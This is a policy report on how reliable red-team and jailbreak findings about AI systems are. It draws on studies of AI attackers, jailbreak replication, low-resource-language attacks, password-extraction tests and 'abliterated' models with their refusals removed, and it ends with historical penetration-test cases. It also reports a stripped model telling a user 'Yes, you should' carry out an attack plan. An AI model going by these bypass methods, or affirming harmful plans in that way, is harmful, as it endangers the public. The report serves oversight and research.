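In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured how much results vary when the target and instructions stay the same. Erdem set up a server with three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop open to a database attack, a login with a weak password, and a file store that anyone could open. Four AI models each tried to break in 100 times, with up to 25 turns per run. The study tested AI as the attacker rather than the target, but it is still relevant because many red teams now use AI to attack.

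| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Different attack paths in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 |

If two testers had each run GPT-4o-mini once, they would have disagreed 49% of the time about whether it could break into all three services. A tester who ran qwen five times would have seen no complete break-in 24% of the time. Earlier studies of AI attackers typically used between one and ten runs per model. Even with 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for rates near 50%.

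GPT-4o-mini's 56 complete break-ins each followed a different path. A second tester could therefore get the same success rate without reproducing any of those paths, and a defender who blocked the path in one transcript might not stop the next attack.

Claude's figures are not comparable with the others because Erdem's software accidentally ran Claude at a higher temperature, and Anthropic's servers were overloaded that night, which cut 39 runs short. The software recorded each overload error as a refusal, so an early draft reported that Claude had refused 42% of the time. Erdem had kept complete logs and found in them that all 91 "refusals" were the same server error. Claude succeeded in all 58 runs that had no server errors, so by the formula for an unbroken run of successes, its success rate without the outage would probably have been above 95%.

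Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't remove mistakes in the test itself. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an international network of government AI institutes had two models attempt each of 79 computer-security puzzles ten times. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on only some attempts, and the other did so on 39. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. On another, both models failed all ten times, probably because the test machine could not download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. That consistent result is poor evidence about the models' ability.

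### Another team, the same procedure

In its first exercise, in late 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested whether three institutes would get the same result from the same model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 96.4% on school maths problems in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

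If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code, they would probably have agreed on about 90%, and nobody would have looked for a mistake. A second team is more likely to catch errors if it writes its own code.

The institutes also had unusually favourable conditions, including a model that anyone can download, questions with known answers, and weekly meetings. Their scores on a reading test still differed by more than nine points, mainly because the American team had put more work into its instructions to the model. Jailbreak tests add further choices, such as what counts as harmful. The network, now called NAAIMES, describes its second exercise in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

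In the third exercise, software judges and human annotators disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks in which agents might commit fraud or leak private data, depending on the judge and the language. People also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without anonymising them has leaked private data.

A team that repeats a test with a different judge may get a very different result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu. The attacks succeeded 96% of the time according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to one that scored the content of the responses. The team acknowledges that the thesis behind its study does not fully record which responses each judge received.

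A second team can get success rates close to those published for an attack when it matches the original conditions. For *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks from their papers and, where available, the original code. The new success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the team did extra work on attacks that scored more than 10 points below the published rate but not on those that scored above it.

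Tests by human experts are harder to replicate. GAO's investigators improvised, and another tester can't copy their intuition the way they could copy an automated test's settings. The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), is about automated evaluation. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot, where engineers from a rival company would probably look for different faults than advocates for underserved patients would. Having several testers work separately and reporting each one's result would at least show how much the outcome depends on the tester.

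Early red teams seldom published enough for others to reproduce their results. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found no standard for reporting them. Organisers published examples of harmful output in only three cases, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. They usually disclosed the cost of crowd workers but not of experts. Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every safety concern came close to "security theater".

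### A later version or a similar system

Companies often update a model without changing its name, sometimes to make it more resistant to attack, but an update can also make it less resistant. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 53 did not give enough detail to identify the model tested. They then ran the same set of attacks, 1,000 attempts in all, on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. The attacks, which tried to extract a secret password, worked 4.6% of the time on the earlier version and 16.1% on the later one.

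Downloaded models vary too, because people compress them to run on cheaper computers. One version of Meta's CodeLlama revealed the password in 18% of attempts at full size and in 70% when heavily compressed.

Outsiders can sometimes detect when a company has changed the model behind its service without announcing it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical method for analysing tests and shows that it can reveal such changes.

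Even two models built the same way can have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small models, three for each of 25 sets of training data. The three differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the data. The team gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

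They then tried 91 jailbreak templates on each model. When two models shared the same original training run, the best template for one was also the best for the other 67% of the time. For models from separate runs on the same data, the figure was 27%. But the prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less successful on a model from another run. So a claim that one jailbreak is the *most* effective may not hold after retraining, even if the jailbreak still works. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the figures may differ for larger systems.

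### When the second team fails

If a researcher reports a jailbreak in March and a second team cannot reproduce it in June, the finding may have been false, or the company may have fixed the flaw. The June test alone cannot show which, because the attack would fail in both cases.

The second team first has to rule out bad luck. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. After that, the most useful step is to run the attack on both the version first tested and the current one.

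| Version first tested | Current version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack fails | The finding was right, and a later change blocked the attack |
| Attack works | Attack works | The finding was right, and the fault remains |
| Attack fails | Attack fails | The finding was wrong, or the record leaves out something the attack needs |
| Attack fails | Attack works | The record names the wrong version or settings, or an update introduced the fault |

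This comparison is possible only if the first tester recorded the date and exact version. The company must also have kept both the old model and the old filters, since the fault may have been in either.

Without such a record, a company that repairs a fault quickly can make an accurate critic look wrong. For example, Anthropic added jailbreak detection to Fable 5 before restoring access, so a failed attempt to reproduce the June result in July would be very weak evidence that the June report was false.

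The company's repair may also block only the exact prompt in the report, so that a rerun fails but a reworded version still works. The second team should therefore try close variants before telling officials that the fault is gone.

### Checking an attack without publishing it

Publishing enough detail for others to check a jailbreak can also let them use it. Withholding the code offers limited protection. Fang and colleagues' agents took an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a working attack, and for eight of the 30 attacks the agents had only the paper's text.

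The danger of publishing depends on the attack and the target. Erdem published all 400 logs, but the target was Erdem's own server and its weaknesses were well known. Publishing is also less risky once a company has repaired the fault everywhere, which is impossible for open-weight models. Those models are the easiest to retest because anyone can keep the exact version. The conflict between checking and safety is therefore sharpest for them.

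Most of a test's record is safe to publish, because an attacker gains little from knowing the model's version, the number of attempts or the judge's error rate. Testers usually need to withhold only the prompts and the dangerous answers, and they can still make those available for checking.

A tester can seal the record by giving the complete transcripts to a trusted body and publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file would change the code, so anyone who later sees the transcripts can check whether the tester has altered them since publishing the hash. Sealing takes little effort, but it does not prove that the transcripts were genuine to begin with or show whether the tester withheld other tests.

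A rerun by a trusted second team is stronger evidence, because the team sees for itself whether the attack works. It can receive the prompts in confidence, but it needs access to the system. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK AI Security Institute might not get to test the two companies' new models. Both companies were expanding their work with other outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). If a company can choose who checks a finding about its own product, officials have reason to ask how independent the check is.

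Of these remedies, only access to old versions can show whether a fault existed and was later repaired. It is also the most demanding, because the company must store retired systems and let testers run them, including versions with known weaknesses. A government could limit the burden by requiring companies to keep each version for a fixed period and restore it only when someone disputes a serious finding.

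Sealing should come first, since a second team needs an accurate account of the attack whichever version it tests.

### The minimum record

Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test. Together with the problems found in later studies, it suggests that a finding needs at least the following on record:

- the exact version of the system, the date and time, and whether the tester used an app, a developer connection or a downloaded copy
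- the settings, including temperature, limits on answer length, background instructions, available tools and any known filters
- the threat model, the goals of the attack and the definition of success
- the prompts and code, or a hash of them and the name of whoever holds the originals
- the number of campaigns and attempts, including failures, and the rule for when to stop
- the testers' skills, hours, tools and costs, and anything the company told them about its safeguards
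- the judge's identity, version and instructions, and its measured error rates on this system
- complete logs, including error messages and any identification number the company's system gives each response
- what the tester told the company and when, and what the company says it changed
- what the tester has withheld, and why.

Identification numbers would help settle disputes like the one over the alleged Fable 5 answers, some of which Anthropic said had come from elsewhere. Detailed results also let readers catch errors in a summary. Seah and colleagues write in their summary that higher temperatures reduced one model's accuracy, but their detailed results show the drop in the other model.

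Testers who cannot record everything should record the version, the date and the complete logs first, because these may be impossible to recover later. A better judge can mark the same answers again a year later, but only if the tester kept them.

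## Which findings get reported, and which do not?

Before a finding about a harm reaches a lawmaker, someone has to choose to test for that harm, get access to the system, decide when to stop testing, publish the result and draw attention to it. Findings drop out at every step, and those that reach lawmakers are not a fair sample of what testers learned. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises because some results are more likely than others to be sought, published or noticed.

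Bounties and news coverage reward successful attacks, which makes systems look weaker than they are. Company control of access, confidentiality terms and the threat of legal action hide system failures, which has the opposite effect. These pressures are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different findings. For example, an amateur who finds a jailbreak by luck will probably post it, but a specialist who breaks an unreleased model under contract may never be allowed to disclose it.

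### Which harms, and which testers

The US government's testing agreements with the major AI laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that other help for terrorists falls outside these agreements, and finds no sign of plans to measure it systematically. It presents a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two thirds of those on operational security (how to avoid detection), planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The article suggests that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. The figures fit that explanation, but requests about explosives are also easier to recognise as dangerous.

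The choice of harms also depends on who defines a failure. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observed three public events. They found that members of the public could test only systems that companies had already built. A participant who thinks a chatbot should not give medical advice at all can report a bad answer but has nowhere to record that objection.

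Independent testers also risk losing access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some companies ran official access programmes, but researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped them get into its programme. Some researchers chose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or told only close contacts what they had found.

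Much of this evidence comes from the experiences of Longpre's team and their informal talks with colleagues. It shows that the pressures exist but not how many tests they prevented, and nobody can count the researchers who never started testing.

### When testing stops

A tester who keeps trying until an attack works will always end with a success if the system can be broken. Bounties encourage this because they pay nothing for a well-documented failed attack. GAO avoided the problem by setting a time limit in advance.

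Companies can test a system until it passes and report only the pass. Suppose a faulty system fails an audit 80% of the time. If the company runs the audit up to ten times without fixing anything, it has an 89% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8^10). Retesting after a repair is good practice, but readers need to know about the earlier runs to distinguish it from repeating the audit without a repair.

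### A thousand teams and ten reports

Suppose that 1,000 teams test a system, each has a 1% chance of defeating it, and only the successful teams publish. Readers will see about ten reports, usually between 4 and 16. Anyone who treats these as ten successes in ten campaigns, and applies the formula for an unbroken run, will conclude that the success rate is above 74%. Including the 990 failures would give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

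The number of reports doesn't help either, because it depends on how many teams tried.

| Teams that tried | Chance that each succeeds | Reports of success, on average | Unpublished failures, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

Publishing a few of the failures is not enough to correct the impression. In general:

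odds of success among published results = true odds × (chance of publishing a success / chance of publishing a failure)

If 1,000 teams attack a system and ten succeed, the published results can make the system look much weaker than it is. When every successful team publishes but only one in 100 unsuccessful teams does, readers will see about ten successes and ten failures, and attacks will seem to work half the time.

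Now suppose a company controls publication. It hires the 20 teams in the third row, each with a 50% chance of success, and its contracts allow only clean results to appear. Readers again see about ten reports, all of them clean. Using the formula for a clean result, they would put the success rate below 26%, when it is 50%. The same system, tested by the same teams, can therefore look easy or hard to break depending on which results are published.

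In the first case, the ten reports still prove that the system can be defeated. The unreported failed attacks affect only claims about how often attacks succeed or which of two systems is safer.

### The exercise without a report

In October 2024, researchers attacked several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise connected with the US standards agency NIST. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 people took part over two days and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The targets included Meta's Llama and Synthesia's video avatar generator. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

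The government never published the report. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that such studies had been "very difficult" to release under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers wrote a report that was never published, but only hints at the reason.

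NIST did release a report on a related pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes tests of seven applications from five organisations, with scenarios such as a television guide that should not reveal spoilers. So officials were willing to publish some red teaming, but the published scenarios were much less sensitive than recruitment by terrorists. That difference is compatible with a political motive, but also with ordinary caution about security.

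The figure of 139 is public because journalists reported it, but on its own it is little evidence of how weak the systems were. Outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed or how the flaws were divided among the targets. The total also depends on what counts as one method, since asking Llama the same thing in four languages could count as one or four.

The choice of testers and systems also affects which flaws get reported. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organisers (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explain that they drew the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round with 457 participants. This is a sensible way to find flaws quickly and would raise the number found, but the results show what unusually good attackers can do. The systems came from four owners who had applied to take part. A company that expected an embarrassing result had little reason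 to apply, which would probably lower the number of flaws found.

Officials may have lost more because the report's findings on NIST's own framework for generative AI risks went unpublished. The exercise also tested that framework, and testers reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for revising the framework and for more testing of this kind. The report could have informed both efforts if it had been published.

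### Confidential government tests

NIST announced in May 2026 that its testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. The executive order of 2 June called for measures to keep its voluntary pre-release tests confidential, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Order After Debate Over Its Reach* (2026). Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the reported pause in a 26 June letter to two senior White House officials, and an accompanying statement asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

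The agency still published some findings. On 23 July it posted NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, the two institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software attacks.

CAISI's published assessments of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all focus on Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. Together, the assessments could be misleading even if each is fair. If CAISI's findings on unreleased American models stay private, the public record will contain more failures by Chinese developers even if both groups perform equally well.

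Confidentiality is reasonable because a report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or give attackers a working method. CAISI could still publish how many models it has tested, which harms it tested for, and how many models it found to have a serious flaw, without naming the models.

### What the press repeats

GAO's prepared prompts failed on all four chatbots before its improvised campaigns succeeded, but the headlines reported only the successes. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) at least limited the finding to major platforms, while *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) extended it to generative AI in general.

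Both headlines are defensible as statements that something can happen. But someone who reads only the headline will not learn that copying published jailbreaks had failed, which matters when judging how much skill an attacker needs. Journalists understandably leave this out, because chatbots refuse harmful requests too often for another refusal to be news.

News coverage can also correct a mistake. After seeing AI models with their safeguards removed, Representative Andy Ogles said they were available on "kind of the black market". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* pointed out that people can download them from Hugging Face and GitHub, two large public websites. This affects the choice of remedy, because a government can regulate or negotiate with a lawful website but not a black market.

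### What lawmakers saw

Ogles had attended a demonstration on 22 April 2026 by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security. NCITE (2026) let members of Congress type requests into "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to remove their ability to refuse. Representative Andrew Garbarino asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

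The House Homeland Security Committee hosted NCITE again on 1 September, this time with seven laptop stations and demonstrations for all of Congress. A congressional staffer got a step-by-step plan for a terrorist attack from the model, typed "Should I do this?" and got the reply "Yes, you should." An under secretary at the department told NCITE that typing a request and watching the answer appear was "irreplaceable" for a member of Congress.

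The demonstrations are almost no evidence about the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A model that cannot refuse will comply however good or bad those companies' safeguards are, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico article reproduced by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes one comparison by NCITE, in which a guarded model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration and an abliterated one gave instructions. The refusal shows that the guarded model resisted one plain request. GAO's investigators also met refusals, but got past them within 12 hours.

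The demonstrations are much better evidence about freely available models. They show that such models exist, that using them takes no skill, and that they will answer questions a commercial chatbot would refuse. Anyone can repeat the observation. NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and reported that a free tool can produce a new one in minutes. Those figures measure the supply of models, but not how many people use them or for what.

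A quick and detailed answer does not show uplift either. The organisers concealed the models' names in April, so outsiders could not look up how capable they were, and removing a model's refusals can make it less accurate. A lawmaker reading a plan in a hearing room cannot tell whether it would work or whether a web search would have produced the same thing. The "Yes, you should" is also hard to interpret without a control. If the model would also have said yes to "Should I call this off?", it was just agreeing with the user, which would be dangerous for a different reason.

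Tech Against Terrorism's pilot provides some of the missing comparison. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, including two with their refusal removed, and tried each prompt once without a jailbreak. Overall, the models fully refused in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model supplied a similar number of responses, the 25 intact models fully refused about 61%. Ordinary safeguards therefore make a large difference when someone simply asks, but they fall far short of the complete protection that a single refusal might suggest.

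The pilot also compared answers with what an AI agent could find by searching the web. About a third of all responses were judged to give real help beyond an ordinary search. This comparison partly measures uplift, but nobody tried to carry out the tasks, and the organisation that graded the answers also campaigns for more testing of this kind.

A rule for commercial chatbots would not affect the models NCITE showed, because users can run them on their own computers. To act on the demonstrations, lawmakers would have to look at how developers release open-weight models and which websites host the altered copies.

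### What public comments bring to regulators

Anyone can also submit evidence to a federal agency in a written comment when the agency proposes a rule or asks for information. The agency has to consider comments on a proposed rule before it decides.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the sources cited in these comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies, and had 2,664 left after removing very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against hand-marked comments. The model found about 90% of the sentences containing a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

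Businesses cited less in their public comments than any other kind of organisation. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. This is evidence against the theory that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. But the study did not measure other ways companies reach officials, including lobbying and testimony.

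About 42% of research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. That share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them, including civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations, accounted for more than half of all self-citations. An official who sees the same finding in five comments should therefore check whether they all rely on the same test.

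The study sorted sources into research, legal material, government material and websites, so it cannot show how many citations were to adversarial tests. It also counted citations without checking whether the commenters described the sources correctly. Still, it suggests a gap in the written record, because AI companies hold many of the most detailed test results and businesses put less evidence into their comments than other organisations did.

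### What the remedies would cost

Testers could register their plans in advance, giving the threat model, the goals, the number of campaigns and the rule for stopping. In the example of 1,000 teams, a reader would see 1,000 plans and ten reports, and would know that 990 results were missing. Governments can already do this. NIST's evaluation plan for the ARIA pilot is dated 16 August 2024, before that autumn's tests.

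Registering a test takes a few hours of a tester's time, and running the register takes some public money. A larger problem is that a company could read the plan and prepare for the test, so the register would have to keep plans sealed until the test was over. A tester can also try an attack privately and register it only after it works. Registration suits improvised attacks badly, since nobody can list in advance the ideas that will come up in a conversation. Officials could still accept an unregistered success as proof that an attack is possible, while relying on registered tests for claims about how often it works.

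Reporting every attempt would deal with unreported failures more directly. This is easy for the organiser of a contest or bounty, who already has the logs, though somebody still has to judge the unsuccessful attempts and remove private information. It is impossible when the attempts come from thousands of unconnected people. The number of attempts can also mislead, because a company could add weak attempts to lower the success rate. Ten successes in 1,000 serious attempts is 1%, but adding 9,000 feeble ones that fail would reduce it to 0.1%. The number is therefore useful only if the report also describes the testers' skill and how many hours they spent.

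Researchers may also avoid running some tests because they fear being sued or losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Universities or nonprofits could decide who qualifies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have comparable protections.

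Progress since then has been mostly voluntary. The US Copyright Office acknowledged the legal gap but granted no exemption, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a framework that companies can adopt to authorise and protect testers, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes. Such a framework does not protect people who test companies that have not adopted it, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to adopt it.

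The main drawback of protecting researchers is the need for screening, because criminals would claim to be researchers. If nothing else changed, protection would also make published reports exaggerate a system's weakness even more. If it doubled the number of teams in the example from 1,000 to 2,000, readers would see about 20 reports of success instead of about 10, and an unchanged system would seem twice as weak as before.

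A shared register of flaws would help officials recognise duplicate reports. Software companies have long used common identification numbers to show when two reports describe the same fault. An AI register could show that ten alarming reports concern one jailbreak, or that a jailbreak found in one company's model also works on four others. Somebody would have to pay experts to check and merge the entries, and the experts would need a rule for what counts as one flaw. The register would also be a target for thieves, since it would hold working attacks on systems that companies had not yet repaired. It would list only successful attacks, so its total could rise because systems got worse or because more people were looking for flaws. Officials would need to know the number of attempts to tell which.

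## When have penetration tests changed a government decision?

Governments have acted on penetration tests without knowing how often real attackers succeed. In four American cases, testers broke into military networks, voting machines and weapons. Critics usually objected that the tests were unrealistic, and they were often partly right. But the objection mattered less than they hoped, because most of the decisions depended on whether a break-in was possible, not how common break-ins were.

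### Eligible Receiver, 1997

From 9 to 13 June 1997, a red team of about 30 people from the National Security Agency (NSA) attacked the US Defense Department without warning, in an exercise named Eligible Receiver 97. Martelle (2018) explains in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to change American policy. The team had no special access, and the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998) that it used public information and publicly available tools and stayed within the law.

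The Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* describes a simulated attack on power and emergency telephone systems, followed by real intrusions into many military computers. The defenders had little ability to detect an attack and no structure for coordinating a response. One of the red team's leaders later said that the defenders were "on the run by the third day", although the attackers had used only about 30% of what they had prepared.

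In July 1998 the Joint Chiefs ordered a task force to be set up to defend the Defense Department's networks. According to an official history by JTF-GNO, the task force's successor, they rejected giving the job to the agency that ran the networks because it was outside the chain of command. They also rejected using one of the military's major commands because choosing one would have taken too long. The task force began work on 30 December 1998, with a planned staff of 24, and eventually evolved into US Cyber Command.

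The exercise was not the only cause. Thirteen months passed before the Joint Chiefs gave the order, and during that time, in February 1998, real intruders broke into defence systems in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. Officials considered whether a hostile state was preparing an attack, but the FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California. Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) reports that the task force's first commander said the task force grew out of Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise reinforced the lesson. Nobody can tell whether the exercise alone would have been enough.

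*An Electronic Pearl Harbor*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized the exercise at the time. It pointed out that the Pentagon had published no proof that the red team could have shut down the power system. It also ridiculed a scenario in which people who were emailed that 911 had failed would all dial 911 and overload it, and it added that some of those raising the alarm worked for companies that sold computer security. These are good objections to the simulated attack on infrastructure, but they do little to weaken the evidence from the real intrusions or the finding that nobody was in charge of stopping them.

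The case for reorganising did not depend on a base rate, since any network that faces attack needs somebody responsible for defending it. The available figures were poor anyway. Officials often repeated that the department had suffered 250,000 attacks in 1995. The department had estimated this from about 500 reports by assuming that victims reported only 0.2% of attacks (500 / 0.002 = 250,000). GAO's *Information Security* (1996) gives the same total but puts the share of attacks detected and reported at about 1 in 150, which would imply 75,000 attacks from 500 reports.

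GAO states in the same report's summary that attacks succeed 65% of the time. That rate came from the department's tests of its own systems, but readers could easily mistake it for the success rate of real intruders. Minihan was more candid with the senators: "we have no indication of how many attacks are actually occurring". The Joint Chiefs could create a task force without that number, but they would have needed at least an estimate to decide how large it should be.

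### California's voting machines, 2007

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, all of which the state had already approved for elections. Matt Bishop led the red teams, and David Wagner led the teams that reviewed the documents and source code, according to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*. The work began on 31 May and took about two months. Another vendor did not submit its system in time, according to Government Technology's *Findings Released in California's Top-to-Bottom Voting System Review*.

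The red teams compromised all three systems. However, Bishop (2007) notes in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams made no assumptions about procedures that vendors, the state or counties might use to compensate for weaknesses in the machines.

Bowen withdrew the approvals and then restored them with conditions. If a machine crashed, for example, officials had to take it out of service, check by hand all the votes cast on it, and reinstall its software before using it again. Hart faced looser auditing rules than the other two companies and no limit on how many of its electronic machines counties could use. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that Hart got these terms because its machines were less vulnerable in some ways.

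Critics called the red-team results unrealistic, arguing that they did not show a voter could compromise a machine during an election. The university's experts could read source code that vendors keep secret, so they knew where to look. They had weeks in a laboratory, while a voter has a few minutes in a booth. They also faced none of the procedures that protect a real election, such as seals on the machines, poll workers who watch the room, and checks before and after the vote.

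Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten would-be attackers can get enough time with a voting machine, nine in ten of those can defeat it, and one in ten of those who defeat it evades the seals and audits. The overall chance of success is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.9%. A laboratory test measures only the 90%, so a reader who took that for the chance of a stolen election would overestimate it by a factor of 100. GAO avoided much of this problem in its chatbot tests by using ordinary subscriber accounts.

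Blaze (2007), who worked on the source-code reviews, replied that the criticism was unfair. His team had found deep weaknesses in all three companies' software, so the red teams had succeeded because the machines' built-in protections did not work properly. The reviews came out just before Bowen's legal deadline of 3 August, so her decision did not rest on the break-ins alone.

Each part of the objection also has a specific answer. Source code is hard to keep secret, because a vendor's staff can read it and someone could steal it. Bishop thought the testers had too little time, and called this the study's major problem in a passage that Schneier quotes in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*. Counties keep their machines for years, which gives a patient attacker far longer than two months.

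The critics' best point is about procedures. The tests cannot show whether seals and audits would have stopped an attack, because the red teams deliberately left them out. But the critics had not shown that the procedures worked either, and Blaze expected that protecting these machines in a real election would be very hard. The multiplication above also assumes that the attacker is an outsider. An election worker who stores the machines has plenty of time with them and may be the person who checks the seals. If that worker always gets access and has a 50% chance of escaping notice, the overall chance rises from 0.9% to 45%.

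By setting conditions, Bowen partly conceded the argument that good procedures can make a weak machine acceptable. If they can, it is reasonable for the state to require those procedures instead of hoping every county has them.

The state had approved the machines as fit for use, and the tests showed that the machines' own protections could not justify that approval, so she did not need to know how often anyone had tampered with a Californian election. But giving Hart easier terms required a judgment about which systems were harder to attack, and a list of successful break-ins would not have provided it.

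### Virginia's paperless machines, 2017

At the DEF CON hacker conference in July 2017, organisers set up a "Voting Village" where any attendee could attack voting machines (Blaze, Braun and colleagues, 2017, *DEF CON 25 Voting Village Report*). Participants broke into several models, and one participant posted the password for a system used in Virginia. Cortes (2017), the state's elections commissioner, told Congress that he then knew he had to act before the next election.

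As well as relying on the conference, Virginia's elections department asked the state's information technology agency to assess the paperless machines, and the agency judged them insecure. On 8 September the State Board of Elections voted 3–0 to immediately withdraw approval from every machine that recorded votes directly in its memory. SC Media's *Virginia decertifies certain voting machines over hacking, integrity concerns* reports that 22 localities had about two months to replace their equipment.

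The objections to California's tests apply even more strongly to DEF CON. A conference hall has no poll workers, and a crowd of hackers has no common method and little reason to record failed attempts. The state agency's review partly answers these objections, but VACo's *State Board of Elections Decertifies DRE Voting Machines* reports that the full results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. The posted password is harder to dismiss because anyone could now try it on a machine in Virginia, however artificial the setting in which someone found it.

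DEF CON mostly sped up a change that was already under way. Verified Voting (2017), a campaign group, reminded the board that many earlier studies had found faults in the same machines. Virginia withdrew Diebold's AccuVote TSX, among other models, ten years after California's testers had compromised Diebold's system. WhoWhatWhy's *Virginia Says “No” to Touchscreen Voting* notes that state law already required the remaining machines to go by 2020. The conference therefore sped up their removal by at most about three years.

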